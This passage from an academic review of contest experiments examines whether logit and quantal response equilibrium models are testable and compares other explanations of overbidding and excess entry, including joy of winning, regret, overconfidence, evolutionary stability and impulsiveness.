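| 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 69% |
| 70 | 40% | 50% | 22% | 44% |
| 110 | 0 | 19% | 0 | 18% |

Most entry rates in the table are consistent with a pull towards one half, but the rate for groups of three with a fee of 40 is not. The Nash entry rate there is one half, so noise in the entry decision alone would leave it unchanged, and overbidding should lower it, yet 69% of contestants entered. Entrants bid 39 points on average, more than twice the Nash amount of 18, and lost about 32 points each after paying the fee.

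Nearly a fifth of participants paid 110 points for the chance to win 100. They had little opportunity to learn from such losses, since they faced each fee only once. They also received the points for the fee at the start of the round, on top of their usual 120. Duffy and colleagues suggest that a fee may affect people differently from an equivalent outside option.

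## When a logit equilibrium is a sound model, and how it can be tested

A logit equilibrium is a reasonable model of a contest if choices near the best one lower a player's expected payoff only slightly, players have had enough feedback to form roughly correct beliefs, they choose independently of each other, and one value of λ describes their behaviour in more than one version of the contest. Experimenters can check these conditions, and have good reason to, because the general form of quantal response equilibrium can match any choice frequencies in a single game.

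### Checking payoffs, beliefs and independence

Noise has the largest effect when payoffs are fairly flat around the best choice. Payoffs are usually this flat in lottery contests between equals, where even doubling the Nash bid lowers a player's payoff only a little.

To check whether payoffs are flat, a researcher can calculate what each option would have earned against the rivals' actual choices and compare the losses from not choosing the best option with 1/λ, which sets the size of the noise. If most of these losses are much larger than 1/λ, the logit equilibrium is usually close to Nash equilibrium, and a large departure from Nash needs another explanation. If all options earn the same, the model predicts that players choose them equally often, so it can't explain why bids cluster around one amount.

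Players' beliefs can be roughly right only if they have had a chance to see how others behave. Experimenters usually repeat the contest and show the results after each round. They can then ask players to predict each other's choices, or check whether average bids have settled. Duffy, Matros and Valencia's participants faced each entry fee only once, which makes their entry rates a weak test of any equilibrium model. Incorrect beliefs also distort the estimate of λ, because a player who responds exactly to a mistaken belief can look like one who responds carelessly to a correct belief.

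Players' choices may not be independent when the same people meet repeatedly. Suppose two players can each take a sure 40 or enter a contest for a prize of 100, which a lone entrant gets without bidding. If both enter, they bid 25 each and earn 25 each on average. The players can coordinate perfectly by taking turns to enter, so that each enters half the time and never meets a rival. A researcher who assumed independent choices would calculate that entry earns 62.5 on average, see that players chose it only half the time, and wrongly conclude that λ is zero.

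Haile and colleagues suggest testing directly whether players' actions are independent. In this example, if the players chose independently, both would enter in a quarter of the rounds, but they never enter together. The test requires separate data for each player, whereas experimenters usually pool data from everyone in the same role. Forming new groups each round makes turn-taking difficult while still letting players learn what people typically do.

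### Why a good fit can show nothing

With unrestricted noise, quantal response equilibrium can match any choice frequencies in any finite game, as long as every option has positive probability. Haile and colleagues prove this by constructing noise to fit the data.

Suppose a weak contestant loses 1.5 on average by bidding 5 and earns nothing by staying out, yet bids 90% of the time. Let the payoff from staying out have no noise, and let the noise on the bid be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, so that it averages zero, as the definition requires. Then 90% of the time the bid seems to be worth −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, and the player bids. Replacing 0.9 with any other probability, and adjusting the −18 to keep the average at zero, would make the player bid with that probability instead.

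Requiring the same distribution of noise for both options doesn't solve the problem if the two draws can be related. For example, the noise on staying out could be equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10, and the noise on the bid could always be 2 higher, wrapping round to the bottom of the range when it would exceed 10. Both then have the same distribution, but the bid's noise is still 2 higher 90% of the time, so the player again makes the losing bid 90% of the time.

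In a game, rivals' observed choice frequencies determine what each option earns on average, so a researcher who is free to choose the noise can fit the model to each player's choices separately. A good fit to one game is therefore uninformative unless the researcher restricted the noise beforehand.

The logit rule is such a restriction, but how much it rules out depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss one of McKelvey and Palfrey's examples, in which each player has three options. Once λ is above a certain level, each player almost never chooses one of the options, and the logit equilibria allow almost any split between the other two, as long as the better one is chosen at least as often. A good fit to the data from that game therefore shows little more than that people avoid a bad option. Haile and colleagues recommend calculating the full range of outcomes the model allows before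 judging its fit. In the three-person congestion game with an outside option of 0.91, for example, the model allows only a fifth of the possible entry rates.

### Regular quantal response equilibrium

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of this result by placing conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. In a regular quantal response equilibrium:

- every option has positive probability;
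- choice probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change;
- raising an option's expected payoff, while the others stay the same, raises its probability (responsiveness);
- an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff (monotonicity).

The logit rule meets all of these conditions, but so do many other rules. Monotonicity excludes the contestant who makes a losing bid 90% of the time. It excludes more as the number of options grows. If five bids have different expected payoffs, their probabilities can be ranked in 120 ways, and monotonicity allows only one.

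The conditions also restrict how often players can choose each action. In one version of matching pennies, Row wins 9 if the players choose Up and Left, and every other win or loss is 1. Row does better with Up if Column chooses Left more than a sixth of the time. Column does better with Left if Row chooses Up less than half the time. Monotonicity then requires Row to choose Up at least half the time and Column to choose Left between a sixth and a half of the time. These ranges cover one sixth of all possible pairs of choice probabilities.

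If the prize of 9 rises, Row must choose Up more often in any regular equilibrium. Nash equilibrium predicts no change, because Row's probabilities depend only on what makes Column indifferent. Goeree and colleagues cite several experiments in which people did respond to their own payoffs. They also show that if each player can have a different λ, logit equilibria can produce every outcome in the permitted region. In this game, the logit formula therefore adds no restriction beyond the regular conditions unless both players have the same λ.

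Noise that is independent and identically distributed across options guarantees monotonicity, but plausible noise may not meet those conditions. In another example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the noise is normally distributed, with a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The player chooses the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Something similar could happen in a contest if the value of a large bid is harder to judge than that of a small one. However, Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence of such behaviour.

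In a later introduction to the subject, Goeree and colleagues call the criticism irrelevant in practice, because almost all applications assume independent and identically distributed noise and apply the same model to several versions of a game. Haile and colleagues agree that such assumptions can make the model testable. Both sides therefore accept that a test of quantal response equilibrium also tests the researcher's assumptions about the noise.

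A test of monotonicity, meaning that people choose better options more often, can show whether a failure of the logit model is due to its formula. In Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy's lottery with convex costs, most participants bid between 20 and 30, although smaller bids would have earned more. No regular quantal response model in which people care only about expected earnings can produce that pattern. Letting people differ in precision wouldn't help, because if everyone chooses better options more often, so does the group.

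Evidence about entry can be harder to interpret, because the conclusion can depend on how the choice to enter is modeled. When three potential entrants faced a fee of 40, 69% of Duffy and colleagues' participants entered, at a loss. This violates monotonicity if entry is a separate yes-or-no decision. If staying out is one option in a long menu of bids, the 31% who stayed out could still have made the most common choice.

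### Tests that need no formula for the noise

Other tests compare versions of a game that differ only in their payoffs. They allow any distribution of noise, as long as it is the same in every version. Suppose that a player can bid 0, 5 or 10 in a lottery contest while the rivals bid 37.5 in total. If the player's value for the prize rises from 30 to 45, the expected payoff from a bid of 5 rises by 1.8 and that from a bid of 10 by 3.2. If the player then bid 10 less often, 5 more often and 0 as often as before, their behavior would be inconsistent with quantal response.

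Haile and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They rank the options by how much their expected payoffs have risen, and check whether the total probability of the top-ranked options has fallen. They also propose a test that removes options. If the noise and the rivals' behaviour stay the same, removing one bid must not make any other bid less likely. Rivals' behaviour stays the same only in certain games, such as contests in which one player bids before the other, so the test suits only those.

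Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a more general test and ran an experiment to apply it. For any two versions of a game, quantal response requires that

sum over options of (change in expected payoff × change in probability) ≥ 0

Probability must therefore move, on balance, towards the options whose payoffs have risen most. In the lottery example, moving 10 percentage points from a bid of 10 to a bid of 5 gives 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 3.2 = −0.14, which fails the test. With three or more versions, the test also covers longer cycles, such as from A to B to C and back to A, because choices can pass every pairwise comparison and still be inconsistent as a set. Choices that pass for every cycle satisfy a property called cyclic monotonicity.

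The 96 students in the experiment played card games in which both players chose 1, 2 or a joker. In the basic version, Row won 30 if one player chose 1 and the other chose 2, or if both chose the joker, and won 10 otherwise. Column won 10 when Row won 30, and 30 when Row won 10. Three other versions changed some of Row's payoffs but none of Column's. In Nash equilibrium, Row chooses each card a third of the time in all four versions.

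The next table compares the basic version with one in which Row won 20 instead of 10 if both players chose 1. The average payoffs are based on how often Column players chose each card.

| Row's card | Basic version: average payoff | Basic version: chosen | Changed version: average payoff | Changed version: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 27% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 35% | 19.7 | 22% |
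| Joker | 17.3 | 38% | 17.3 | 31% |

In the basic version, Row players chose better cards more often. In the changed version, card 2 earned the most because Column chose card 1 almost half the time. Yet Row players chose card 2 least. They may have noticed that card 1 now paid more without considering how Column would respond. The sum for this pair of versions is about −0.09.

The four games give 20 comparisons for each role, or 40 in all. In the pooled data, Melo and colleagues rejected quantal response, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All the evidence against it came from the Row players, whose payoffs varied between versions. Allowing for risk aversion did not change the result.

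Separate tests of each participant rejected the hypothesis for only 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. One interpretation is that people follow quantal response but differ in how they do so. However, participants violated 42% of the inequalities on average, and 10 or 20 rounds of each game may have been too few to distinguish real violations from chance. The simulations that demonstrated the test's power used at least 1,000 observations. The individual tests also check only whether someone responds sensibly to opponents, not whether the whole group is in equilibrium.

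### Does the same λ work elsewhere?

All of these comparisons assume that the noise stays the same from one version to another, which in the logit model means a constant λ. Researchers often estimate a new λ for each version, which leaves this assumption untested. Haile and colleagues mention one study in which a single noise distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, but other studies reject a constant distribution or find that it predicts poorly across games. In several studies, the best-fitting λ also changed as players gained experience.

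Results from contest experiments are similarly mixed. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's estimates for entry were almost identical for prizes of 50 and 200. Lim and colleagues needed a lower λ for groups of nine than for groups of two or four. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin had to rescale payoffs by the outside option.

Noise may also grow with the stakes in settings other than contests. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite an experiment in which choices remained about as variable when payoffs rose from a few dollars to several hundred. A version of Luce's rule that raises payoffs to a power fits such data better but, like the original rule, doesn't work with negative payoffs.

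The estimated λ can also change with the stakes because people differ in precision. Suppose half of a group has λ = 0.4 and the other half chooses at random (λ = 0), so the average λ is 0.2. The table shows how often the group chooses the better of two options, and the λ a researcher would estimate by treating all its members as identical.

| Payoff gap between the options | Precise half | Random half | Whole group | Estimated λ |
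|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 50% | 59% | 0.192 |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0.105 |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.027 |

The estimate is below the average λ in every row. Added precision improves a person's choices less and less, so the precise half can't make up for the random half's mistakes. The bias grows with the stakes because the precise half soon stops making mistakes while the random half makes as many as before. A researcher might conclude that noise increases with the stakes even though nobody's λ has changed. This could explain part of the instability in λ in contest experiments, where some people compete in nearly every round and others hardly ever do.

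Estimating a separate λ for each person can reduce the bias if there are enough rounds. Modelling the whole group as one noisy player may not work even in principle. Melo and colleagues cite a proof that when a varied population chooses among at least four options, there may be no independent and identically distributed noise that reproduces its average behaviour, even if every individual follows a quantal response rule. Most contests offer many more than four possible bids.

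Out-of-sample prediction is a stronger test than fit. A researcher estimates λ in one version of a contest and uses the same value to predict behaviour in another. When λ is chosen to fit the data, the logit model can hardly fit worse than the Nash equilibrium it approaches as λ grows, but it can predict badly when λ is fixed in advance. The λ that matched Allison, Lepore and Shafran's three-bidder auction predicted the average bid with six bidders almost exactly, but the λ for Lim and colleagues' groups of four predicted bids far too low for groups of nine.

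A successful prediction should also be closer to the actual average than a prediction based on random choice, since random choice often gets the direction right. To explain participation, the model should predict how many players bid nothing or almost nothing, since it can match average spending while getting the number of serious contestants wrong.

### Dropping exact beliefs

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) still assume that players choose better options more often, but they don't require players' beliefs to be exactly right. They argue that it is odd to model people as making mistakes while assuming that they know everyone's choice probabilities, which even the researcher can usually calculate only with a computer. Players might instead learn these probabilities from experience, but they would all still need to hold the same beliefs.

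In an M equilibrium, a player is more likely to choose options with higher expected payoffs, and those expected payoffs rank the options in the same order as the payoffs implied by others' actual behaviour. Beliefs can therefore be wrong, as long as correcting them would not change the ranking. In Boosey and colleagues' experiment with the high outside option, participants expected about three other entrants when the usual number was about two. Staying out was the better choice in either case, and more than 60% stayed out. Their beliefs contradict quantal response equilibrium but are compatible with M equilibrium.

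The theory has no λ to estimate. It gives sets of possible choices, each with a set of supporting beliefs, rather than one prediction for each level of noise. Together, the sets of choices contain every regular quantal response equilibrium, so data that fall outside all of them are also evidence against regular quantal response equilibrium.

Goeree and Louis tested the theory with five versions of matching pennies. They changed a player's payoffs by amounts that depended only on what the opponent did, such as an extra 40 whenever the opponent chose A. This doesn't affect the difference in payoff between the player's own options, so Nash and logit equilibrium each predict the same behaviour in all five games. But choices and stated beliefs differed significantly between the games, and beliefs did not match choices in any of them. Participants chose the best response to their own stated beliefs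 65% of the time.

The average choices in all five games were within the M-equilibrium set, which covers one sixth of the possible combinations. The theory allows behaviour to differ between the games but does not predict how. Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam found a similar effect in a contest, where a separate payment that participants could not use for bidding lowered their bids by a third.

Another experiment tested a limit of the logit rule. Under this rule, a player can't choose an option more than a third of the time if it earns less than the average of two alternatives. Other regular rules allow this, as long as the option earns more than one of the alternatives. Goeree and Louis used this difference to design a game with some M equilibria that no logit equilibrium can produce, and 62% of choices fell in that region. In a different game, average choices fell outside every M-equilibrium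 set. They attribute this to players holding beliefs from different equilibria, and found that most groups of participants with similar beliefs chose roughly as the theory predicts.

*S Equilibrium* (2023) criticises the theory for allowing unrealistically large sets of choices even in simple games. It also argues that the condition on beliefs can be too strict, because beliefs must rank even the inferior options correctly. That could be a serious problem in a contest with a hundred possible bids, where a player may know which bids are sensible but not which of two very bad bids is worse.

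### Dropping independence

In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) allow players' choices to be correlated so that they can model play among people, among AI systems and between the two. Their model starts from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody can gain by disobeying. It allows limited gains from disobeying and selects the most spread-out set of probabilities within those limits. Any given limits produce exactly one prediction. In twelve games between people, the model's average distance from the data was 0.0040, compared with 0.0093 for logit equilibrium. Its advantage was only 3% in games between AI systems. Logit equilibrium fitted the human–AI data better, but Zhao and colleagues had constructed those data by combining separate human and AI frequencies as if the choices were independent.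 The main version of the model is also very flexible. In a game with two players and two options each, it has four adjustable limits to match three free frequencies. A version with a single limit, which is fairer to compare with a logit model with one λ, had an average distance of 0.0072 in the human games. All these results measure fit to the data used for estimation, not prediction of new behaviour.

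## Other explanations of excess entry and overbidding

Apart from decision noise, people may enter too many contests or bid too much because they enjoy winning, overrate their own chances, misjudge how rivals will behave or want to earn more than their rivals. Most models of these causes assume exact best responses and change what the players want or believe.

In a lottery contest, wrong beliefs can explain only part of the overbidding. Whatever their rivals bid, players who care only about expected earnings never gain by bidding more than a quarter of the prize, for the same reason that the two-player logit density can't peak above V/4. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, average bids exceeded that limit for every group size. Many participants must have made mistakes or had some motive besides expected earnings.

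### Joy of winning

If winning is worth w on top of the prize, each of N equal players bids

(N − 1)(V + w) / N²

Joy of winning also makes entry more attractive and can bring in excluded players. If the rivals' bids stay the same, Player 3, who values the prize at 30 and faces bids of 37.5, takes part when w is above 7.5.

Experimenters measure w by asking people to bid for a prize of zero, where every bid loses money. Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, reports that more than 40% of participants in one experiment still bid. Those who bid more for the zero prize also tended to bid more for a prize of 120 (rank correlation 0.31).

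The joy of winning that such bids imply seems too small to explain most overbidding. In *Strategic Thinking in Contests*, Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 188 students compete in pairs for a prize of 8 tokens. The Nash bid is 2, but the average bid was 4.0, which fits the formula only if winning itself is worth another 8 tokens. The same students bid an average of 0.59 tokens for a prize of zero. That implies a w of about 2.4, which would raise the bid for the 8-token prize only to 2.6. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy winning only when there is a prize to win, in which case the zero-prize contest understates w.

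A fixed extra value of winning, w, is also hard to reconcile with how overbidding changes with group size. It raises bids by the same percentage in every group, but Lim and colleagues' participants exceeded the Nash bid by 32% in groups of two, 60% in groups of four and about 230% in groups of nine. To match these bids, w would have to be about a third of the prize in groups of two and more than twice the prize in groups of nine.

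Joy of winning is a better explanation for the bids in Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy's lottery with convex costs. It raises a player's best bid, so it can produce the cluster of bids above the Nash bid that a logit equilibrium does not predict. It is also consistent with the lower bids when the prize is shared.

### Regret about entering

Boosey and colleagues add regret to joy of winning to explain why entrants who had given up a larger outside option bid more in the same contest. In a simple version of this idea, an entrant who gives up F and then loses feels a regret worth r·F. With a chance p of winning, the expected payoff from bidding x is

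p(V + w) − (1 − p)rF − x = p(V + w + rF) − rF − x

During the bidding, regret over losing has the same effect as a larger prize, because winning also avoids the regret. But a player who foresees this regret is less willing to enter.

Applying the formula to Boosey and colleagues' overbidding rates gives a fairly steady w of 50 to 61 points, compared with a prize of 120. But r falls from about 2.0 with two entrants to 0.8 with three and roughly zero with five. To explain these rates, regret must weaken as the number of rivals grows. People may blame themselves less for losing to four rivals than for losing to one, but that is an additional assumption.

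Selection may also contribute to overbidding. When the outside option is generous, the people who still enter may be those who most enjoy winning, and they would bid more even without regret.

### Overconfidence

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, study players who overestimate the effect of their own bids. In a lottery contest, such a player acts as if each unit bid bought β > 1 tickets instead of one. A player who bids x against rivals who bid Y in total therefore believes the chance of winning is βx/(βx + Y). All players have the same β, and each knows that the others are overconfident but trusts their own judgement.

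Their entry theorem shows that the number of entrants can increase with β without any decision noise. It applies to equal potential entrants whose outside option is worth less than the prize, in equilibria where a definite number of players enter and at least two are willing to. The cost of bidding must rise in proportion to the bid or faster, and the weight a bid receives must rise in proportion to the bid or more slowly.

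The lottery contest shows why. With n entrants, each bids β(n − 1)V/(β + n − 1)² and expects to earn

V / (1 + (n − 1)/β)²

Players enter until this falls to the value of the outside option. It depends only on (n − 1)/β, so doubling β doubles the number of rivals that an entrant will accept. (The number of entrants then has to be rounded down to a whole number.)

The theorem fits Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's results for the prize of 50 but not for the prize of 200. At β = 1, the formula gives the Nash predictions of two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. At β = 1.7, it predicts three entrants for the small prize and all six potential entrants for the large one. In the second half of the experiment, an average of 2.5 people entered for the small prize and 3.7 for the large one. Overconfidence strong enough to explain the excess entry for the small prize should have produced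 much more entry for the large prize, where fewer people entered than the Nash prediction.

Greater overconfidence raises bids if β is below n − 1 and lowers them if it is above, because a player who already expects to win sees little point in bidding more. With two players it always lowers bids, so it can't explain overbidding in two-player contests. In larger contests, a mild bias can have a large effect. With five players, total bids exceed the prize once β passes about 1.53, which means players think they have a 28% chance of winning when the true chance is 20%. Even then, no player bids more than a quarter of the prize.

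Overconfidence can change who competes as well as how many do, because overconfident players can drive out players who judge themselves correctly. For example, five players with β = 2 bid a total of 1.11 times the prize, so under the exclusion rule a sixth player with the same value and accurate beliefs stays out.

### Evolutionary stability and relative payoffs

In evolutionary models, behaviour spreads if it earns more than other behaviour. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, look for a strategy that no single deviant can outperform in a small population. Nash behaviour fails this test because a player who bids slightly more than the Nash amount loses almost nothing but reduces everyone else's chance of winning, and so earns more than they do.

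Gu and colleagues prove that the stable bid is n/(n − 1) times the Nash bid for any given probability of taking part, where n is the number of potential contestants. When players choose whether to pay an entry cost below the value of the prize, the stable entry rate is never below the Nash rate, and it is higher whenever the Nash rate is below 100%. With three potential entrants in a lottery contest and an entry cost c, measured as a fraction of the prize, the entry rates p solve

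- Nash equilibrium: 1 − (3/2)p + (11/18)p² = c
- Evolutionary stability: 1 − (5/4)p + (5/12)p² = c

If the cost is so low that no solution is below one, everyone enters. The next table compares these rates with entry in Duffy, Matros and Valencia's groups of three, where the prize was 100.

| Fee | Nash entry | Evolutionarily stable entry | Observed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
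| 25 | 70% | 83% | 71% |
| 40 | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 70 | 22% | 26% | 44% |

Evolutionary stability helps explain entry at the fee of 40, where noise alone can't explain why the entry rate was above one half. It also predicts a bid of 30 at that fee, closer to the observed 39 than the Nash bid of 18. Including fees, the three players would spend 126% of the prize on average. But evolutionary stability can't explain why a fifth of participants stayed out when the fee was 11.

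Players who deliberately maximise the difference between their own payoff and the average payoff of the others make the evolutionarily stable bids, so the model can also be read as describing spite or a concern for status. In either reading, the effect should shrink in larger groups, because hurting one rival matters less when there are many. Bids should exceed the Nash level by 100% in groups of two, 33% in groups of four and 12.5% in groups of nine. Lim and colleagues' participants instead overbid more in larger groups. Bruner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people bid about as much against a robot as against another person, which is hard to reconcile with spite.

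### Reasoning a few steps ahead

In level-k models, players' beliefs are wrong because they underestimate how much their rivals think. A step-0 player chooses at random, a step-1 player responds to step-0 rivals, a step-2 player to step-1 rivals, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, each player instead believes that rivals are a mixture of people who take fewer steps. A single parameter, the average number of steps, usually determines how common each type of player is.

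With exact best replies, these models predict too little bidding in Lim and colleagues' contest, because the best reply to random bids is below the Nash bid against one rival and zero against three. Players who reason at least one step also never bid more than a quarter of the prize, so the overbidding would have to come from players who choose at random.

Lim and colleagues therefore combine a cognitive hierarchy with logit responses. In the earlier contest with bids of 10 and 30, each repeated response is the choice of a level-k player who reasons one step further than the previous one, and at λ = 0.1 these responses converge to the logit equilibrium. If nearly everyone takes many steps and the responses converge, players' beliefs become correct. Lim and colleagues show that in the lottery contest the logit equilibrium is a limiting case of their model.

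Since the hierarchy includes the equilibrium as a limit and has an extra parameter, it can hardly fit worse than the equilibrium. Its advantage in their data is small, though they regard it as some support for dropping the assumption of correct beliefs. The hierarchy doesn't remove the main difficulty with the logit equilibrium, because the estimates of both models imply less rational behaviour in larger groups.

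Limited reasoning may matter most before people have experience. *Competitive Burnout* (Amegashie, Cadsby and Song, 2005) studies an all-pay contest in which four or eight people competed for two places in a second stage. The estimated average number of steps of reasoning was close to zero in the first of eight periods, but with eight people it was substantially higher in the second period. The limited-reasoning model's predictions often failed in later periods, when participants had learned how others behaved.

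People may also differ in precision, meaning how strongly they respond to payoffs, without knowing how precise others are. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) shows that the cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a model in which players underestimate others' precision. In its experiments, players differed in precision and underestimated that of others, but only in some games.

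### Attitudes to risk and loss

Fear of losing money works against overbidding. Sheremeta (2016), in *Impulsive Behavior in Competition*, shows that if two players count each unit lost as ℓ units gained, the equilibrium bid is

V / (3 + ℓ)

For a prize of 8, the bid falls from 2 at ℓ = 1 to 1.6 at ℓ = 2. The value of taking part falls by the same proportion, so loss aversion should reduce entry too. In Sheremeta's experiment, 96% of participants were loss-averse and 67% were risk-averse. More loss-averse participants bid somewhat less (rank correlation −0.16), but even the most loss-averse participants bid more than 3 on average. Risk aversion was almost unrelated to bids.

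Another possibility is that people exaggerate small chances of winning. In his 2014 survey, Sheremeta gives an example with 15 players in which a standard formula for this bias raises predicted total bids slightly above the prize. But the formula also implies that people are less sensitive to changes in middling probabilities, so it lowers predicted bids between two equal players by about half, whereas real pairs overbid.

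### Impulsiveness

Sheremeta's 2016 experiment tested many of these explanations on the same people. The 184 students competed once in pairs for a prize of $8 and could bid up to $10. They then stated what they expected their rival to bid, bid for a prize of zero, and completed tasks that measured social preferences, attitudes to risk and loss, impulsiveness and mathematical ability. The average bid was $3.62, compared with a Nash bid of $2. About 91% of the students bid more than the best reply to the bid they expected from their rival, so mistaken beliefs were not the main cause of overbidding.

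Sheremeta measured impulsiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Students who solved all three bid $2.56 on average, and those who solved none bid $4.38. Taken separately, a higher bid for a prize worth nothing, a willingness to sacrifice joint earnings to get ahead, and a poor understanding of the rules were also associated with higher bids. When Sheremeta analysed all the measures together, only the reflection score and the student's belief about the rival remained significant.

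Impulsive people may bid more simply because their choices are noisier. Random bids between $0 and $10 average $5, so people with a lower λ should bid more in this contest. Capping bids at $3 would distinguish this explanation from eagerness to win. The average bid of impulsive people should move towards $1.50, below the Nash bid, if their choices are only noisier, but stay above $2 if they are eager to win.

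Bruner and colleagues also found that students with lower reflection scores bid more. In a second contest, they asked each student to suggest a bid to a teammate and explain it in a message. Students whose messages stressed winning without weighing the cost bid about 1.9 tokens more in the individual contest, holding the other measures constant. But of the 188 messages, one reader identified only 22 of this kind and another only 29. These students' higher bids therefore account for roughly 0.2 to 0.3 of the 2 tokens by which the average bid exceeded the Nash prediction.

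### Observations that separate the explanations

Researchers can rarely identify the cause of overbidding from bids alone, but they can rule out several explanations by looking at entry and bids together. The table shows which way each explanation, taken alone, usually moves behaviour from the Nash prediction.

| Explanation | Entry when Nash entry is high | Entry when Nash entry is low | Bids between two equals |
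|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | Lower | Higher | Higher, unless the maximum bid is low |
| Joy of winning | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Regret about entering | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Overconfidence | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Evolutionary stability | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Loss aversion | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| **Typical experimental result** | Lower | Higher | Higher |

In Boosey and colleagues' experiment, overbidding of about 50% with the low outside option implies a w of 60 points. If everyone felt that much joy, 92% would enter with the low option and 33% with the high one, compared with Nash rates of 77% and 23%. The observed rates were 48–57% and 36–37%, so only the prediction for the high option is close. Adding regret lowers both predictions. With w = 54 and r = 1, they are 68% and 21%, and no positive w with a fixed r matches both observed rates. Noise in the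 entry decision moves both predictions toward the observed rates.

This evidence is weaker if people differ. Suppose some participants love winning and the rest care only about money. Those who love winning would enter even with the high option, which would raise entry above the Nash rate. With the low option, their heavy bidding would make the contest unattractive to the others and could push entry below the Nash rate. The same people would then enter round after round, as many did in Morgan, Orzen and Sefton's experiment, whereas independent noise would make everyone enter occasionally.

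Bids after entry are evidence against noise as the only explanation. With a fixed λ, overbidding as a percentage of the Nash bid should grow with the number of rivals. But in Boosey and colleagues' study, among entrants with the high outside option, it was less than half as large with four rivals as with one. A fixed λ also can't explain why bids depended on the outside option that entrants had already given up.

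### What combined models cost

Because each explanation misses part of the evidence, researchers often combine them. Noise can explain the spread of bids and entry rates closer to one half, while joy of winning can raise the most common bid. Kuo and Wang, for example, include a bonus for an upset in voting experiments. Sheremeta's survey describes another model that includes both joy of winning, which 51% of participants showed, and concern for relative payoffs, which 67% showed.

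The extra parameters are hard to tell apart. In Sheremeta's two-player contest, the average bid of $3.62 fits a joy of winning worth $6.48. It fits equally well if players care only about money but subtract 81% of the rival's payoff from their own. A logit equilibrium with a low enough λ can also match it. Changing the prize would help separate the first two explanations, because a fixed joy of winning adds the same dollar amount to the bid at every prize, while a concern for relative payoffs adds the same percentage. The spread of bids helps separate both from noise.

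A model of Boosey and colleagues' contests that includes joy of winning, regret, and separate precisions for entry and bidding has four parameters to match eight averages. It needs at least one more if regret weakens as the number of rivals grows. Researchers can reduce this flexibility by measuring some parameters in separate tasks, as they try to do with the zero-prize contest, and holding them fixed when they predict entry and bids.
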